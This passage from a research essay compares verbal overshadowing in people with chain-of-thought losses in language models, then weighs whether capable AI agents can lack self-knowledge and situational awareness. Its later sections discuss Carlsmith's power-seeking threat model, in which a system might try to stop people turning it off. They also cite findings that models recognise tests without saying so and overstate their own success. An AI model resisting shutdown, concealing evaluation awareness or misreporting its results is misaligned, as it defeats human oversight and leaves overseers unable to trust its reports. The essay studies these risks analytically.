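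The two groups that gave a description have the same number in the first column, so an experiment like the one in 1990 couldn't tell them apart, but they differ in the second. Reluctant witnesses pick everyone less often, including innocent people. Witnesses whose memory has got worse pick the culprit less often and the innocent man more often, which caution alone couldn't cause.

The difference matters in court. If half of all suspects are guilty, then 60 of the 72 suspects picked by witnesses who gave no description are guilty (83%), compared with 45 of the 51 picked by the reluctant witnesses (88%) and 45 of the 60 picked by the forgetful ones (75%). A judge who trusted a witness less because she had described the robber would be making a mistake if describing him had only made her more careful.

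Real experiments with both kinds of line-up have found evidence of reluctance and, less consistently, of lost memory. Mickes and Wixted discuss one by Clare and Lewandowsky in which describing the culprit reduced correct identifications from 80% to 63% and false ones from 13% to about 8%, which looks like reluctance. Wilson and colleagues then used the 1990 video with line-ups of six. Among 717 students who described the robber at once or not at all, the description made no significant difference to how well they could tell him from other men. Among 770 people tested with the 20-minute delay, it reduced correct identifications from 62% to 38%, but false ones only from 9% to 7%. If these people had merely become more cautious, false identifications should have fallen much further. Wilson and colleagues also compared the groups at different levels of confidence, which separates memory from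 willingness to choose more reliably than two percentages can. They found that people who described the robber after the delay were worse at telling him from the others. They got the same pattern when they showed people a single photograph instead of a line-up.

*Lineup identification in young and older witnesses* reports an experiment with a new video in which both age groups made fewer correct and fewer false identifications after describing the culprit. Their ability to tell him from innocent people was slightly, but not significantly, lower. The researchers attributed the effect to caution. But a non-significant drop doesn't show that memory was unharmed. Describing the culprit could easily make a witness both more cautious and a little worse at recognising his face.

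That combination would also explain an odd finding by Mickes and Wixted. In the second round of replications, describing the robber made no difference to how often people picked one of the other men in the line-up. Worse memory should make such mistakes more common and caution should make them rarer, so the two could have cancelled out. But in one of the 1990 experiments, people couldn't say that the robber was absent, and those who had described him still did worse, which reluctance to choose can't explain. The experiment was small, but together with the results of Wilson and his co-authors, it makes some real loss of recognition likely when the description comes late and the test follows at once.

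### Tasting wine without the words for it

If describing a memory makes it worse because words are a poor match for what people saw or tasted, the harm should depend on how well they can put it into words. Melcher and Schooler (1996) tested this on 107 adults in *The Misremembrance of Wines Past*. The 39 novices drank red wine less than once a month. The 43 intermediates drank it about seven times a month but had little or no training. The 25 experts worked with wine or had taken several courses, and drank red about ten times a month. On a short wine quiz marked out of four, the groups averaged 1.1, 1.9 and 3.8.

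Each person tasted a red wine and then spent four minutes either describing it or doing a crossword. They next tasted four wines and rated from 1 to 7 how sure they were that each was the original. Melcher and Schooler subtracted the average rating of the three wrong wines from the rating of the original. A perfect score was 6, and a score of 0 meant the person couldn't tell the original from the others.

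Describing the wine made only the intermediates worse at recognising it. When they didn't describe it, they recognised wines about as well as the experts, but they had few words for what they tasted. Describing the wine made almost no difference to the experts, who had the vocabulary as well as the palate. The novices, who had neither, if anything did better after describing it, perhaps because repeating "bitter" to themselves gave them at least one thing to look for.

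Among people who did the crossword, those who drank red wine more often were better at recognising the wine, whereas recognition among those who described it depended on their quiz score. Describing the wine seems to have made people rely on what they could say about it, which worked for the experts but not for the intermediates.

The experiment had only about a dozen experts in each condition, so it could have missed a moderate harm to them. Experts also differ from intermediates in more than vocabulary. Flegal and Anderson cite a later study by Melcher and Schooler that partly deals with this problem by training people itself, some to recognise mushrooms by sight and others in facts and concepts about them. Later, describing a mushroom harmed only those who had learned by sight.

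The harm to the intermediates also disappeared when they repeated the procedure with a second set of wines. Those who described the wine improved by 2.8 points, although their descriptions were no better. They may have learned to go back to the taste after writing about it. Melcher and Schooler also mention an experiment in which restoring the physical setting where people had first seen something reversed the effect of describing it. If the effect can be reversed, people still had the memory but used something else in its place after describing it, and they could stop doing so.

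### Golfers who described their putting

A golf stroke is at least as hard to describe as a wine. Flegal and Anderson asked 80 golfers, 40 more skilled and 40 less skilled, to practise an unfamiliar putt until they had made three good ones in a row. Half of each group then spent five minutes writing down every detail they could remember of how they had done it. The other half judged how pleasant or unpleasant some words unrelated to golf were. Everyone then putted until they had again made three good putts in a row.

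Among the more skilled golfers, those who described their technique needed twice as many putts as those who judged words, and did no better than the less skilled golfers. Describing the putt had no measurable effect on the less skilled golfers. The University Record's *Overthinking and motor skills* reports that it helped them, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

"Twice as many" makes the loss sound larger than it may have been, because three in a row is a demanding target. If a golfer succeeds with probability *p* on each putt, independently of the others, the average number of putts she needs is

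1/*p* + 1/*p*² + 1/*p*³.

This is 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 when *p* = 0.5 and about 28 when *p* = 0.38. So a golfer who normally succeeds half the time would need twice as many putts on average if describing her stroke reduced her success rate to 38%. These rates are invented, but they show that the golfers could have needed twice as many putts without losing half their skill. The measure is also noisy. A golfer who needs 14 putts on average will often need 5 or 25, so 20 golfers per group are too few to estimate the harm precisely.

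The more skilled group weren't top players either. They reported taking about 42 strokes over nine holes, where a professional would hope for 36 or fewer. The University Record reports that Flegal didn't expect the very best golfers, such as Tiger Woods, to show the effect. The study therefore provides evidence about good amateurs, but little about the experts Montero has in mind.

If describing a skill mainly harms knowledge that people can't put into words, it should do beginners little harm. When other researchers tried a similar experiment on 80 people who had never played golf, describing the putt didn't help them. It did some harm to those who had learned from long distances and made many mistakes, which tends to make people think up rules they can state. It did no clear harm to those who had started close to the hole and made few mistakes. If anything, this is the opposite of what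 we would expect, since the second group should have relied more on knowledge they couldn't put into words, but the difference between the groups could have been due to chance.

Reluctance can't explain the effect in golf, because a golfer who doubts herself still has to hit the ball. Flegal and Anderson suggest other explanations. The brain system that recalls facts and events may compete with the one that runs practised movements, so that five minutes of intensive recall temporarily suppresses the second. Describing the stroke may break it up into its steps, as in Masters's theory of reinvestment. Or the golfer may keep thinking about the parts she has just described while she makes her next putts.

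If the last explanation is right, describing the putt hurt performance by changing what the golfer attended to later, and the study adds little to the experiments in which people watched their own movements. Only the first explanation, that intensive recall suppresses practised movements in general, predicts that describing a putt should also harm another skill that the golfer learned in the same session but didn't describe, just as describing one face can harm memory for another. An experiment in which the golfer described a putt and then threw darts would help to decide between the explanations.

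### An outside object and one's own procedure

The experiments on faces and wine are about how people describe things outside themselves. A witness may be unable to put a robber's face into words, or be misled by her own description of it, but neither means she has failed to understand herself. The same applies to describing someone else's movements. In *Verbal Overshadowing of Memories for Fencing Movements Is Mediated by Expertise*, novices, intermediates and experts watched someone else fence a sequence of lunges and parries, and half of them described it before trying to recognise it among others.

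Only the people who putted, both the golfers and the beginners, were describing their own procedure. Their descriptions were part of an explicit self-model, so the two putting studies are the only ones here in which self-modelling came before worse performance. The skilled golfers who judged words presumably knew their own technique just as well and could have described it if asked, yet they putted normally. The harm came from spending five minutes describing that knowledge shortly before using the skill, not from having it.

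Golf coaches describe their skill every working day. Flegal and Anderson suggest that explaining a skill to others may speed up its decline, so teaching may make coaches worse players. But in the wine study, only people with a trained vocabulary could describe a taste without harming their memory of it, and coaches, who have had years to find good words for a stroke, may be protected in the same way. Comparing coaches with equally good golfers who have never taught would show whether practice at describing one's own actions removes the harm.

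## Whether language models do worse when they reason in words

Describing a face or a putt can make people worse at recognising the face or repeating the putt. Language models can also put a problem into words before they answer, in text called a chain of thought. This usually improves their answers, and developers now build it into their leading models. But it makes answers worse on some tasks, including several where psychologists had already found that putting thoughts into words makes people do worse.

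### Six tasks on which thinking harms people

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, chose six tasks on which deliberation harms people. They compared the answers models gave directly with the answers they gave after a chain of thought. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024:

| Task (score expected from guessing) | GPT-4o, direct | GPT-4o, chain of thought | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, direct | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chain of thought |
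|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging letter strings (50%) | 87.5% | 64.4% | 65.9% | 67.7% |
| Matching faces (20%) | 64.0% | 51.2% | 97.8% | 94.8% |
| Learning labels with exceptions (passes needed, so lower is better) | 2.9 | 12.5 | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| Spotting a contradiction, in one of three sets of sentences (50%) | 53.2% | 93.9% | 65.2% | 67.5% |
| Judging when tilted glasses will spill (25%) | 38% | 40% | 42% | 38% |
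| Choosing the best apartment, when it was clearly the best (25%) | 80% | 87% | 81% | 95% |

For the first task, a model was given 15 strings from an artificial grammar much like Reber's and judged whether another string followed the same rules. Half of the 4,400 test strings did, and the other half had one wrong letter. Eight models did the task both with and without chain of thought. Seven scored lower with it, though three of those lost only about two points. The eighth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, didn't get worse, but an older Claude model answering directly scored higher than it did in either condition.

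The paper's most striking figure is the 36-point gap between GPT-4o answering directly (94.0%) and o1-preview (57.7%), whose built-in reasoning the researchers couldn't switch off. But o1-preview might have been bad at the task even without reasoning, so it is fairer to compare GPT-4o with itself. On 440 strings from ten grammars, GPT-4o scored 94.0% answering directly and 62.5% with chain of thought, so reasoning can lower a single model's score by almost as much.

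In the face task, a model was shown a face and had to pick the same person from five pictures that all fitted the same description. All six vision models scored lower with chain of thought, though for one the drop could be due to chance, and two did worse than guessing both with and without it. Unlike the witnesses to the bank robbery, the models had the original face available throughout, so reasoning can't have spoiled their memory of it.

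In the third task, models sorted ten vehicles into two classes, with feedback after each guess, and went through the list up to 15 times. A simple rule about warm and cold climates gave the right class for eight of the ten. Each vehicle also had a unique licence plate, so a model could match the plate with the answer it had already seen. When GPT-4o answered directly, it was doing this by the second or third pass. With chain of thought, it did better on the first pass, when there were no earlier answers to look up, but then stayed at about eight out of ten.

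The other three tasks showed no consistent harm, and Liu and colleagues suggest a reason for each. People get worse at noticing that two statements contradict each other when they try to explain how both could be true. But the people in that experiment had no training in logic, while models have learned from a great deal of text about it. People judge tilted glasses better when they imagine the movement than when they reason in words, but models probably can't imagine the movement. People choosing an apartment saw 48 facts for four seconds each, while a model can reread them all. These reasons are plausible, but the researchers also changed the tasks to suit models, and they accept that the changes may have removed the harm.

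Liu and colleagues found unusually large losses by choosing tasks this way. They compared their 50 results with 378 earlier comparisons of direct answers and chain of thought. They drew 100,000 random samples of 50 from the earlier results, and none had as large an average loss. This shows that the psychology of deliberation is a good guide to where models may fail, but it doesn't show that models and people fail for the same reason.

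### What went wrong in the reasoning

One of GPT-4o's mistakes shows how reasoning can mislead a model. GPT-4o rejected DGBDQC, a grammatical test string, because it had six letters. It wrote that all the examples had seven, but only six of the 15 did. Every pair of neighbouring letters in DGBDQC also occurs in the examples, so a person who judged by familiar pairs, as people often seem to do, would have accepted it.

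When Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o to look for such pairs, its accuracy with chain of thought rose only from 64.4% to 68.4%, still far below its direct score. Instructions worked much better with the vehicles. When the researchers told the model to focus on the licence plate and check whether it had seen the plate before, it got every vehicle right on the second pass in all 15 trials, with or without chain of thought. The problem in that task was therefore that the model had been reasoning about the wrong feature, not that it was reasoning at all. But the instruction also supplied the best method, which a model facing a new problem wouldn't have.

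Mistakes with faces are harder to fix with an instruction, because the useful details may have no names. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports that vision models match shapes and faces much better when they can name them. When they can't, they fall back on unreliable descriptions, even if their internal representations contain the details they need. Something similar seems to happen to a wine drinker with a good palate and few words. However, further training on the task improved the models without giving them names, so their reliance on words is learned rather than fixed.

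*Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026) reports that GPT-4o also failed to find a pattern in a sequence when it reasoned in words, even though it had partly picked the pattern up. Its next-token probabilities strongly favoured the right answer at certain points in the sequence. The result is only suggestive, because it comes from a small sample and a single wording of the question.

### What happens with newer models

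Nobody appears to have repeated the six tasks with 2026 models. The closest follow-up is *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026). Apsel and Jones reasoned that if stereotypes come from learned statistical associations, as skill at artificial grammars may, chain of thought should weaken them too. They had models assign names such as Ben or Julia to words about careers and families, and scored the answers from −1 to 1, with 1 for a complete stereotype.

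Reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.1's average score from 0.59 to 0.18. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.41, and o3, a different OpenAI model that always reasons, averaged 0.13. Reasoning made almost no difference to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash or Meta's Llama 3.3. Apsel and Jones then tried neutral words that usually appear near positive words, such as "restore", or near negative ones, such as "cause", and found no similar reduction. If reasoning generally overrode statistical associations, it should have weakened these as well. Perhaps reasoning helps some models detect that a question is about stereotypes, which developers train them to avoid.

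The evidence on spelling is also mixed. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) asked models whether strings read the same backwards. After four examples, Qwen3.6-27B was right 95.2% of the time without reasoning and 88.6% with it. Gemma4-31B did about equally well either way. DeepSeek-R1-32B scored higher on several tasks in its "thinking" setting, but its other setting didn't switch reasoning off, so that comparison provides little evidence about reasoning. A palindrome is easy to define in words, so Qwen's lower score with reasoning can't be explained by words being a poor match for the material, though that explanation may be right for faces.

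Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, tested whether models could work out what characters in stories believe, including what one character thinks another thinks. On the hardest stories, o3 scored 83.8% at its lowest reasoning effort and 69.3% at its highest. This compares a model with itself, but it may not show that longer reasoning was worse reasoning, because some failures may have been unfinished answers. The researchers limited responses to 2,048 tokens (pieces of words) where they could, and many of the wrong answers from another model, DeepSeek-R1, were 8,000 to 10,000 characters long, roughly where that limit would cut off English text. When the researchers stopped a smaller model's reasoning at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its score rose from 48.1% to 70.6%. That rise would be expected whether longer reasoning was leading the model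 to wrong answers or the limit was cutting it off before it finished.

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) used 100 trick questions, such as whether to walk or drive when returning a rental car to an agency across the street. Reasoning raised the overall scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by about three points each, but lowered GPT-5.4's score by 27 points on questions about everyday physics and Claude's by 20 on questions with a trick in the wording. Each category had only five questions, however, so one question that went from always right to always wrong would account for Claude's entire loss. With 20 categories, a few such losses are likely by chance.

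Models can also do worse because they reason for too long. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) estimates that overthinking lowered the scores of six reasoning models by 5.6 to 13.4 percentage points on tests of mathematics, science and coding. This is a reason to stop a model's reasoning sooner, but it doesn't mean that the model would have done better with no reasoning at all.

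### What reasoning gains

The losses look smaller when compared with the gains from reasoning on hard problems. In *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025), reasoning raised Claude's accuracy on hard questions about very complex sentences from 18.0% to 58.8%. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) found that reasoning greatly improved models' ability to count items scattered through a long passage. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that reasoning raised GPT-5's score on an official 77-question law school admission test from 93.5% to 98.7%, and Claude Opus 4's from 90.9% to 98.7%. With reasoning, both models still correctly answered every question they had got right without it.

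*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) proposes that reasoning helps on tasks that reward computation and can hurt on tasks that reward recognising patterns. This would explain the results on letter strings and counting. But its example of a pattern-matching task is LogiQA2, a set of logic questions, and in a larger set of law school questions, reasoning helped Claude on logical reasoning and hardly at all on reading comprehension. Unless someone can say beforehand which tasks reward recognising patterns, the proposal mostly redescribes the results.

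How much chain of thought improves scores depends on what counts as a direct answer. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that models often write out their reasoning even when asked for only the answer. To prevent this, they wrote the start of the answer for the model and stopped it a few words later. On 398 competition mathematics questions, Qwen4-Max scored 16.0 points higher with chain of thought than with these forced answers, but only 2.7 points higher than when it was just asked not to show any working.

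Liu and colleagues largely avoided this problem in their letter-string and face tasks by limiting direct answers to ten tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning. But several leading developers no longer let users switch off reasoning in their best models. To repeat the six tasks with those models, researchers would have to check how much reasoning the supposedly direct answers contained. If the models reasoned in both conditions, researchers could miss the harm that reasoning causes.

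### Reasoning about a task is not monitoring oneself

Even if newer models do lose accuracy on some tasks when they reason in words, this wouldn't show that monitoring themselves makes them worse, because a model can reason about a task without monitoring how it does the task. When GPT-4o wrote that every example had seven letters, it made a false claim about the examples and said nothing about how it was judging them. Similarly, a golfer who talks herself through the slope and speed of a green is thinking about the putt. To monitor herself, she would have to attend to how she moves the club or how she chooses her line.

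Chain of thought also changes how a model does the task. A model bases each new piece of text partly on what it has already written, so GPT-4o's false rule about length could affect its answer. A model that reasons in words is more like a child who works out a sum by counting instead of recalling the answer than like a soccer player who dribbles as usual while someone asks about her foot. If the child does worse by counting, that doesn't show that watching herself hurt her performance, and the same applies to the model.

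*Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (2025) reports that a model's written reasoning first grows and then shrinks as training makes it better at a task. Similarly, people need less deliberation with practice. But the model's written reasoning is still about the problem, and its length doesn't measure how much the model monitors itself.

Researchers study self-monitoring in models and usually call it metacognition. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a loop in which a system assesses its own processing and uses the result to decide what to do next. The paper also warns that researchers apply the word to many things, from confidence scores to comments on a finished answer, so one has to ask what a model is monitoring.

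In many experiments, the model is asked for the chance that its answer is right. It could know this without knowing how it reached the answer, just as a golfer can know how well she is putting without knowing how she does it. The timing of the question also makes it hard to tell whether asking makes answers worse. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) asked for confidence after the answer to avoid interfering with the reasoning, and *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) asked in a separate step. Both are sensible ways to measure confidence, but a question can't worsen an answer the model has already given. One method in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) does have the model reflect on its certainty while it reasons. The paper compares how well stated confidence separates right answers from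 wrong ones, and that comparison doesn't show whether the reflection made the answers worse.

*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) examines a model's workings more directly. The researchers showed models labelled examples of their own internal states and asked them to label a new one. They also altered the internal state while leaving the text unchanged, and found that the reports depended on that state. This is evidence that models can report something about what happens inside them. But reporting was the only task, so the experiment could not test whether it disrupts performance on another one.

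The closest test of how self-monitoring affects performance used small artificial agents, not language models. Xie (2026), in *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration*, trained them to find food and avoid predators in a simulated world. Some had extra modules that estimated their confidence, predicted their future internal states and tracked a sense of time. Across 20 training runs for each version, the modules did not significantly improve performance, apparently because their outputs hardly varied and the agents learned to ignore them. When Xie rebuilt the agents so that their decisions depended on the modules, they did somewhat better than agents that ignored the modules, but not significantly better than agents with no self-monitoring.

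This doesn't support the idea that self-monitoring harms a skilled agent, but it hardly tests that idea. The agents had the modules from the start of training, while the golfers and soccer players had to watch a skill they had already learned. The modules also gave the agents something like an implicit self-model, and nobody asked them to describe what they were doing.

### The experiment that is missing

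No published experiment seems to have tested whether a language model does worse at a task when it has to track or explain its own procedure. Almost any extra task can make a model do worse. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) found that instructions about the format of an answer lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by 6 to 10%. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) had models count how often "the" appeared in a text while they answered a question about it. To show that self-reporting itself does harm, an experiment would need to compare it with an unrelated extra task, such as counting words.

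Judging letter strings would be a suitable task. A model could judge a long series and, at unpredictable points, report whether it was relying on pairs of letters or on similarity to whole examples. In other runs, it would report something about the strings or count an unrelated word. The reports should be equally long and about equally hard to produce. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), which had models count while doing a second task, included a length-matched control for a similar reason.

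Suppose the model judged 90% of strings correctly with no second task, 84% while counting words and 75% while reporting its procedure. Having any second task could explain six points of the loss, but not the other nine. Those might come from self-monitoring, or the text the model wrote might have led it to wrong answers, as happened with GPT-4o. To separate these explanations, the researchers could insert a report from an earlier run instead of asking for a new one. If reading the old report lowered accuracy as much as writing a new one, the loss would come from the text rather than the monitoring.

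Researchers would also have to vary how well the model had learned the task. On the explicit monitoring account, reporting should do more harm after long training than early in training, just as attention to the foot slowed experienced soccer players but not beginners. This may not happen in a model, because long training may not join its steps into a routine that attention could break up.

Finally, the researchers would need to check whether the reports were true. They could include some strings that have only familiar pairs but don't resemble any whole example, and others that resemble a whole example but contain unfamiliar pairs. If a model's reports described relying on pairs, it should accept more of the first kind. If its reports didn't match its judgements, it might not have been monitoring its procedure, and any loss of accuracy would show only that inventing an explanation makes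 the judgements less accurate.

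## Whether the evidence shows that capable AI can stay ignorant of itself

Until someone runs that experiment on language models, anyone who thinks capable AI can do without understanding itself has to rely partly on the evidence about people. The argument might go like this:

1. Human experts perform best without an explicit self-model.
2. Capable AI agents resemble human experts in whatever makes this true.
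3. The tasks that matter resemble the skills in which researchers have found it.
4. So a capable AI agent can lack knowledge of its workings.

A further step would make the conclusion much more important:

5. So it can also lack situational facts, such as that it is an AI, that a company trained it and that people can switch it off.

Step 5 would be reassuring if it were true, because an agent that didn't know people could switch it off would have no reason to try to stop them. Step 4 is less reassuring, because an agent might know who can switch it off without knowing how it chooses its words.

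### What "can" means

In steps 4 and 5, "can" might mean only that such an agent is possible. It might also mean that capable agents are likely to be like this, or that nothing will drive developers to build a different kind.

An AI system can be extremely capable and know nothing about itself, at least if all it does is play the board game Go. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that the Go program AlphaGo plans its moves with a model limited to the board. AlphaGo beat the best human players without any information about who had built it or what it was running on.

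Whether a capable AI is likely to stay ignorant of itself depends on how developers train it and what they train it to do. AlphaGo learned only about Go, while a language model learns from much of the internet, including many articles about language models.

Developers might also build agents that know a lot about themselves because that is the cheapest way to build useful ones, even if nobody wants self-knowledge for its own sake. Carlsmith illustrates this kind of incentive with tables. If flammable wood is the cheapest material, manufacturers have an incentive to use it, even if customers would pay just as much for fire-resistant tables. If the human evidence showed that self-knowledge makes an agent worse at its work, developers would have a reason to leave it out.

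### Why watching themselves harms people

The first premise is stronger than the experiments support. The results for soccer players, batters and golfers are evidence that using an explicit self-model at the wrong moment is harmful, but they provide very little evidence that simply having one is harmful.

Experts use explicit self-models in deliberate practice, and a golfer who putts without thinking about her stroke probably still relies on an implicit self-model. An AI agent that closely resembled her would have both kinds of self-model.

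The second premise depends on why attention does harm. It may do harm because people have so little of it. Carlsmith describes the brain as a very limited organ that runs on about 20 watts, with cells that fire at most a few hundred times a second. A batter who attends to her hands may have too little attention left for the ball. But a developer who wants an agent to monitor itself can add more computers. A second copy of the model could read a log of the agent's actions and report mistakes while the first copy kept working.

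The other possible reason is that attention breaks a practised routine back into steps. Extra computing power wouldn't prevent this, because the harm doesn't come from a shortage of it. We don't know whether language models have routines that self-monitoring could break up. But a second copy that only read the log wouldn't control the first copy's steps, so it should avoid this problem too.

This arrangement also makes it harder to tell whether an agent lacks a self-model. Carlsmith imagines automating a chief executive's long-term planning with several systems. One proposes plans, another predicts what each plan would earn, a third predicts whether human judges would find it legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the plan into tasks. Together, the systems try to earn as much as they legally can, though none of them needs to have that aim itself. Similarly, the copy that acts might have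 little self-knowledge while the whole system, including the copy that reads the log, has a lot.

Extra instructions can lower a language model's scores, so a single model that had to do a task and monitor itself might do worse at both. Having a second copy do the monitoring avoids this but costs money. Professional golfers would probably use a second brain to monitor their putting if they could, so we can't infer from their habits what developers will do.

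### A putt and a long project

The third premise compares the wrong kinds of task. A putting stroke takes about a second, and by the time the golfer notices a mistake, the ball is already rolling. A research project may take weeks, so an agent that notices a mistake often has time to correct it.

Suppose that a project has 200 steps, that an agent gets one step in 100 wrong, and that any uncorrected error ruins the result. Without checking its work, the agent succeeds with probability

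0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13.

Now suppose it checks every step and catches nine errors in ten, but that checking is distracting and causes a new, unnoticed error in one step in 500. The chance of an uncorrected error is then 0.001 + 0.002 = 0.003 per step, and the project succeeds with probability

0.997²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55.

Checking makes the agent about four times as likely to succeed. For a golfer who misses one short putt in 100, the same distraction would lower her chance of making the putt from 99% to about 98.8%, and noticing her errors wouldn't help. The numbers are invented, but self-monitoring could do as much harm at every step of a long project as it does to a putt and still be worthwhile.

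Most of this checking is about results. An agent can notice that a graph looks wrong without knowing what led it to draw the graph that way. To avoid repeating the mistake, it needs to know more about itself. For example, it might record that it often mixes up two kinds of data file, and plan an extra check whenever it uses them. That would be an explicit self-model, but of its behaviour rather than the processes behind it.

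### A surgeon and a research agent

A surgeon's work is a better comparison than putting, because it combines practised movements with decisions, colleagues and rules. This is how she and an AI agent running a month-long research project might compare on the four kinds of self-knowledge:

| Kind of self-knowledge | Surgeon | AI research agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Can't say what commands her brain sends to her fingers | Can't say which of its internal calculations produced a sentence |
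| Procedure | Can describe the main steps but leaves many out | Can write out a plan and its reasons, which may not be how it really decided |
| Performance and ability | Knows which operations to leave to a colleague | Needs to judge which experiments it can run and when to ask for help |
| Situational facts | Knows that she is a surgeon, who supervises her and what she may do | Needs at least to know its task, what it may use and whom to report to |

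The surgeon's ignorance of the mechanism behind her skill is hard to remedy because she can't directly observe her own brain at work. An AI agent with access to a copy of itself could study that copy with the same tools that human researchers use, and might even be assigned to do so if it works on AI research. It could therefore learn far more about its mechanism than any surgeon knows about hers, though through research rather than introspection.

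Researchers have only begun to find out how much models can know about their own procedures. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) describes experiments that inject "thoughts" into language models to test how far they can introspect. A model that can sometimes report an injected thought might still be unable to explain why it chose one experiment over another.

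Better evidence comes from tests of how accurately models judge their own abilities. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested was overconfident about its success on programming tasks, though most could tell easy tasks from hard ones better than chance. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a Gemini model that had just attempted a set of tasks estimated that it had succeeded on 77% of them, when it had succeeded on 22%. These results support a version of step 4 without the analogy with golfers, since they show that a model can be good at programming without being able to judge its own skill accurately.

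But this ignorance can cost money. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of contracts that paid a dollar for solving a problem and cost a dollar for failing. They chose the problems so that each model could solve about half, which meant a model that accepted every contract would break even. A model that knew its abilities perfectly would accept only the contracts it could fulfill and earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. With experience, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 earned much more, mainly because they accepted fewer contracts. They became only slightly better at telling which problems they could solve. Businesses that use AI agents face the same kind of costs, so developers have a good reason to make agents better judges of their own abilities.

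The surgeon's knowledge of her situation is the main problem for step 5. Her hand movements became automatic over years of practice, but she never forgot that she was a surgeon or who ran her department. If she did, she couldn't do her job, because she wouldn't know which decisions were hers to make or whom to call when something went wrong. Human experts can't show that ignorance of one's workings brings ignorance of one's situation, because most of them know their situation well without knowing their own workings.

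Current models also have some knowledge of their situation. They often say during tests that they are being tested, and Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 does so significantly more than the company's earlier models. The rate depends heavily on the task and the model. *SayDo* (2026) tested models on hazardous tasks and found that their visible reasoning suggested they suspected a test in 19% of single-turn tests and 6% of tests in which they controlled a simulated robot. But a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which asked two Claude models after each conversation whether it had been a test. Opus 4.6 detected tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but it mentioned being tested unprompted only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for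 Opus 4.5.

### An AI that doesn't know it exists

In 2019, Steven Byrnes proposed a system whose ignorance is almost the opposite of the surgeon's. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* describes an AI that learns to predict missing parts of its data, possibly the whole internet. Its model of the world would give no special place to the AI, its parts or the consequences of what it does. To find a cure for cancer, its operators would ask for the least improbable story in which someone discovers one in the next ten years. They would then test the story's treatment themselves.

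Byrnes imagined this system running on a supercomputer in Mexico. It might learn from the news that an AI project was using that supercomputer, and might even read its own source code, but it wouldn't conclude that it was that AI. *Predictions & Self-awareness* makes a similar point about animals that see a moving animal in a mirror without realising it is them. An AI like this could know more about its own workings than any surgeon knows about hers and still not know which system it is, so knowing how one works doesn't guarantee knowing what one is, or the reverse.

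Byrnes thought such a system would be about as safe as anyone could hope for, since it couldn't try to preserve itself if it didn't know it existed. He called the proposal brainstorming. A reader objected in the comments on *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* that nobody knows how to build an AI like this, and that knowing you affect the world often helps you predict it. For example, if newspapers report the oracle's answers, it could predict tomorrow's news better by recognising that it gave those answers today. Byrnes soon came to think that cutting a system off from information about itself might well make it a worse predictor, because it seems useful to know how one came to believe something.

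His proposal also covers only systems that answer questions. He conceded in a footnote that a self-unaware agent would immediately start modelling itself and adjusting its behaviour to that model. This is hard to avoid. If a research agent changes a setting and the results improve, it has to know that it made the change, or it can't learn what its actions do. It could do this with a simple record of its actions, without knowing who trained it. But if it has also read thousands of articles about AI research agents, it would probably notice that the record describes one.

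### Strategic awareness and the reasons to expect it

Carlsmith is concerned with a kind of situational knowledge he calls strategic awareness. A system that makes plans has it if the models it plans with represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would result from gaining and keeping various forms of power over people and the real world. Roughly, the system could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people turning it off, and would use that understanding to make its plans.

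Strategic awareness comes in degrees and requires little knowledge of how the system works. To answer the question about being turned off, an agent has to know that it runs on computers and that people control them, but not how it arrives at its answer. Hadshar (2023) restated Carlsmith's argument in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* and replaced strategic awareness with situational awareness, which she described as a system's knowing that it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use. The two often go together, but a model might recognise a test without knowing what it could do with more computing power.

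Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect strategic awareness:

| Reason | Why it might lead to strategic awareness | What it could mean for a research agent |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Many valuable tasks require an understanding of what is going on, who else is involved and how to get things done | It knows that computing time is limited and who can give it more |
| Available techniques | Training a general system on a broad picture of the world may be the cheapest way to automate many tasks | It has read about AI companies, safety tests and shutdowns |
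| By-product of sophistication | A system may work out facts that nobody expected it to infer | It guesses from odd file names that its project is a test |

Carlsmith gives most weight to usefulness, and says it would be a substantial comfort if strategically aware planners were not uniquely useful. He thinks even a system that only makes predictions might do better if it planned what data to gather and which lines of reasoning to pursue. Such a plan is partly about the system's own thinking, so a useful system may also need some knowledge of its own procedure. But he also notes that translating a text or classifying a protein doesn't seem to require strategic awareness, that specialised systems may have less need of it, and that developers have reason to avoid it because of its dangers.

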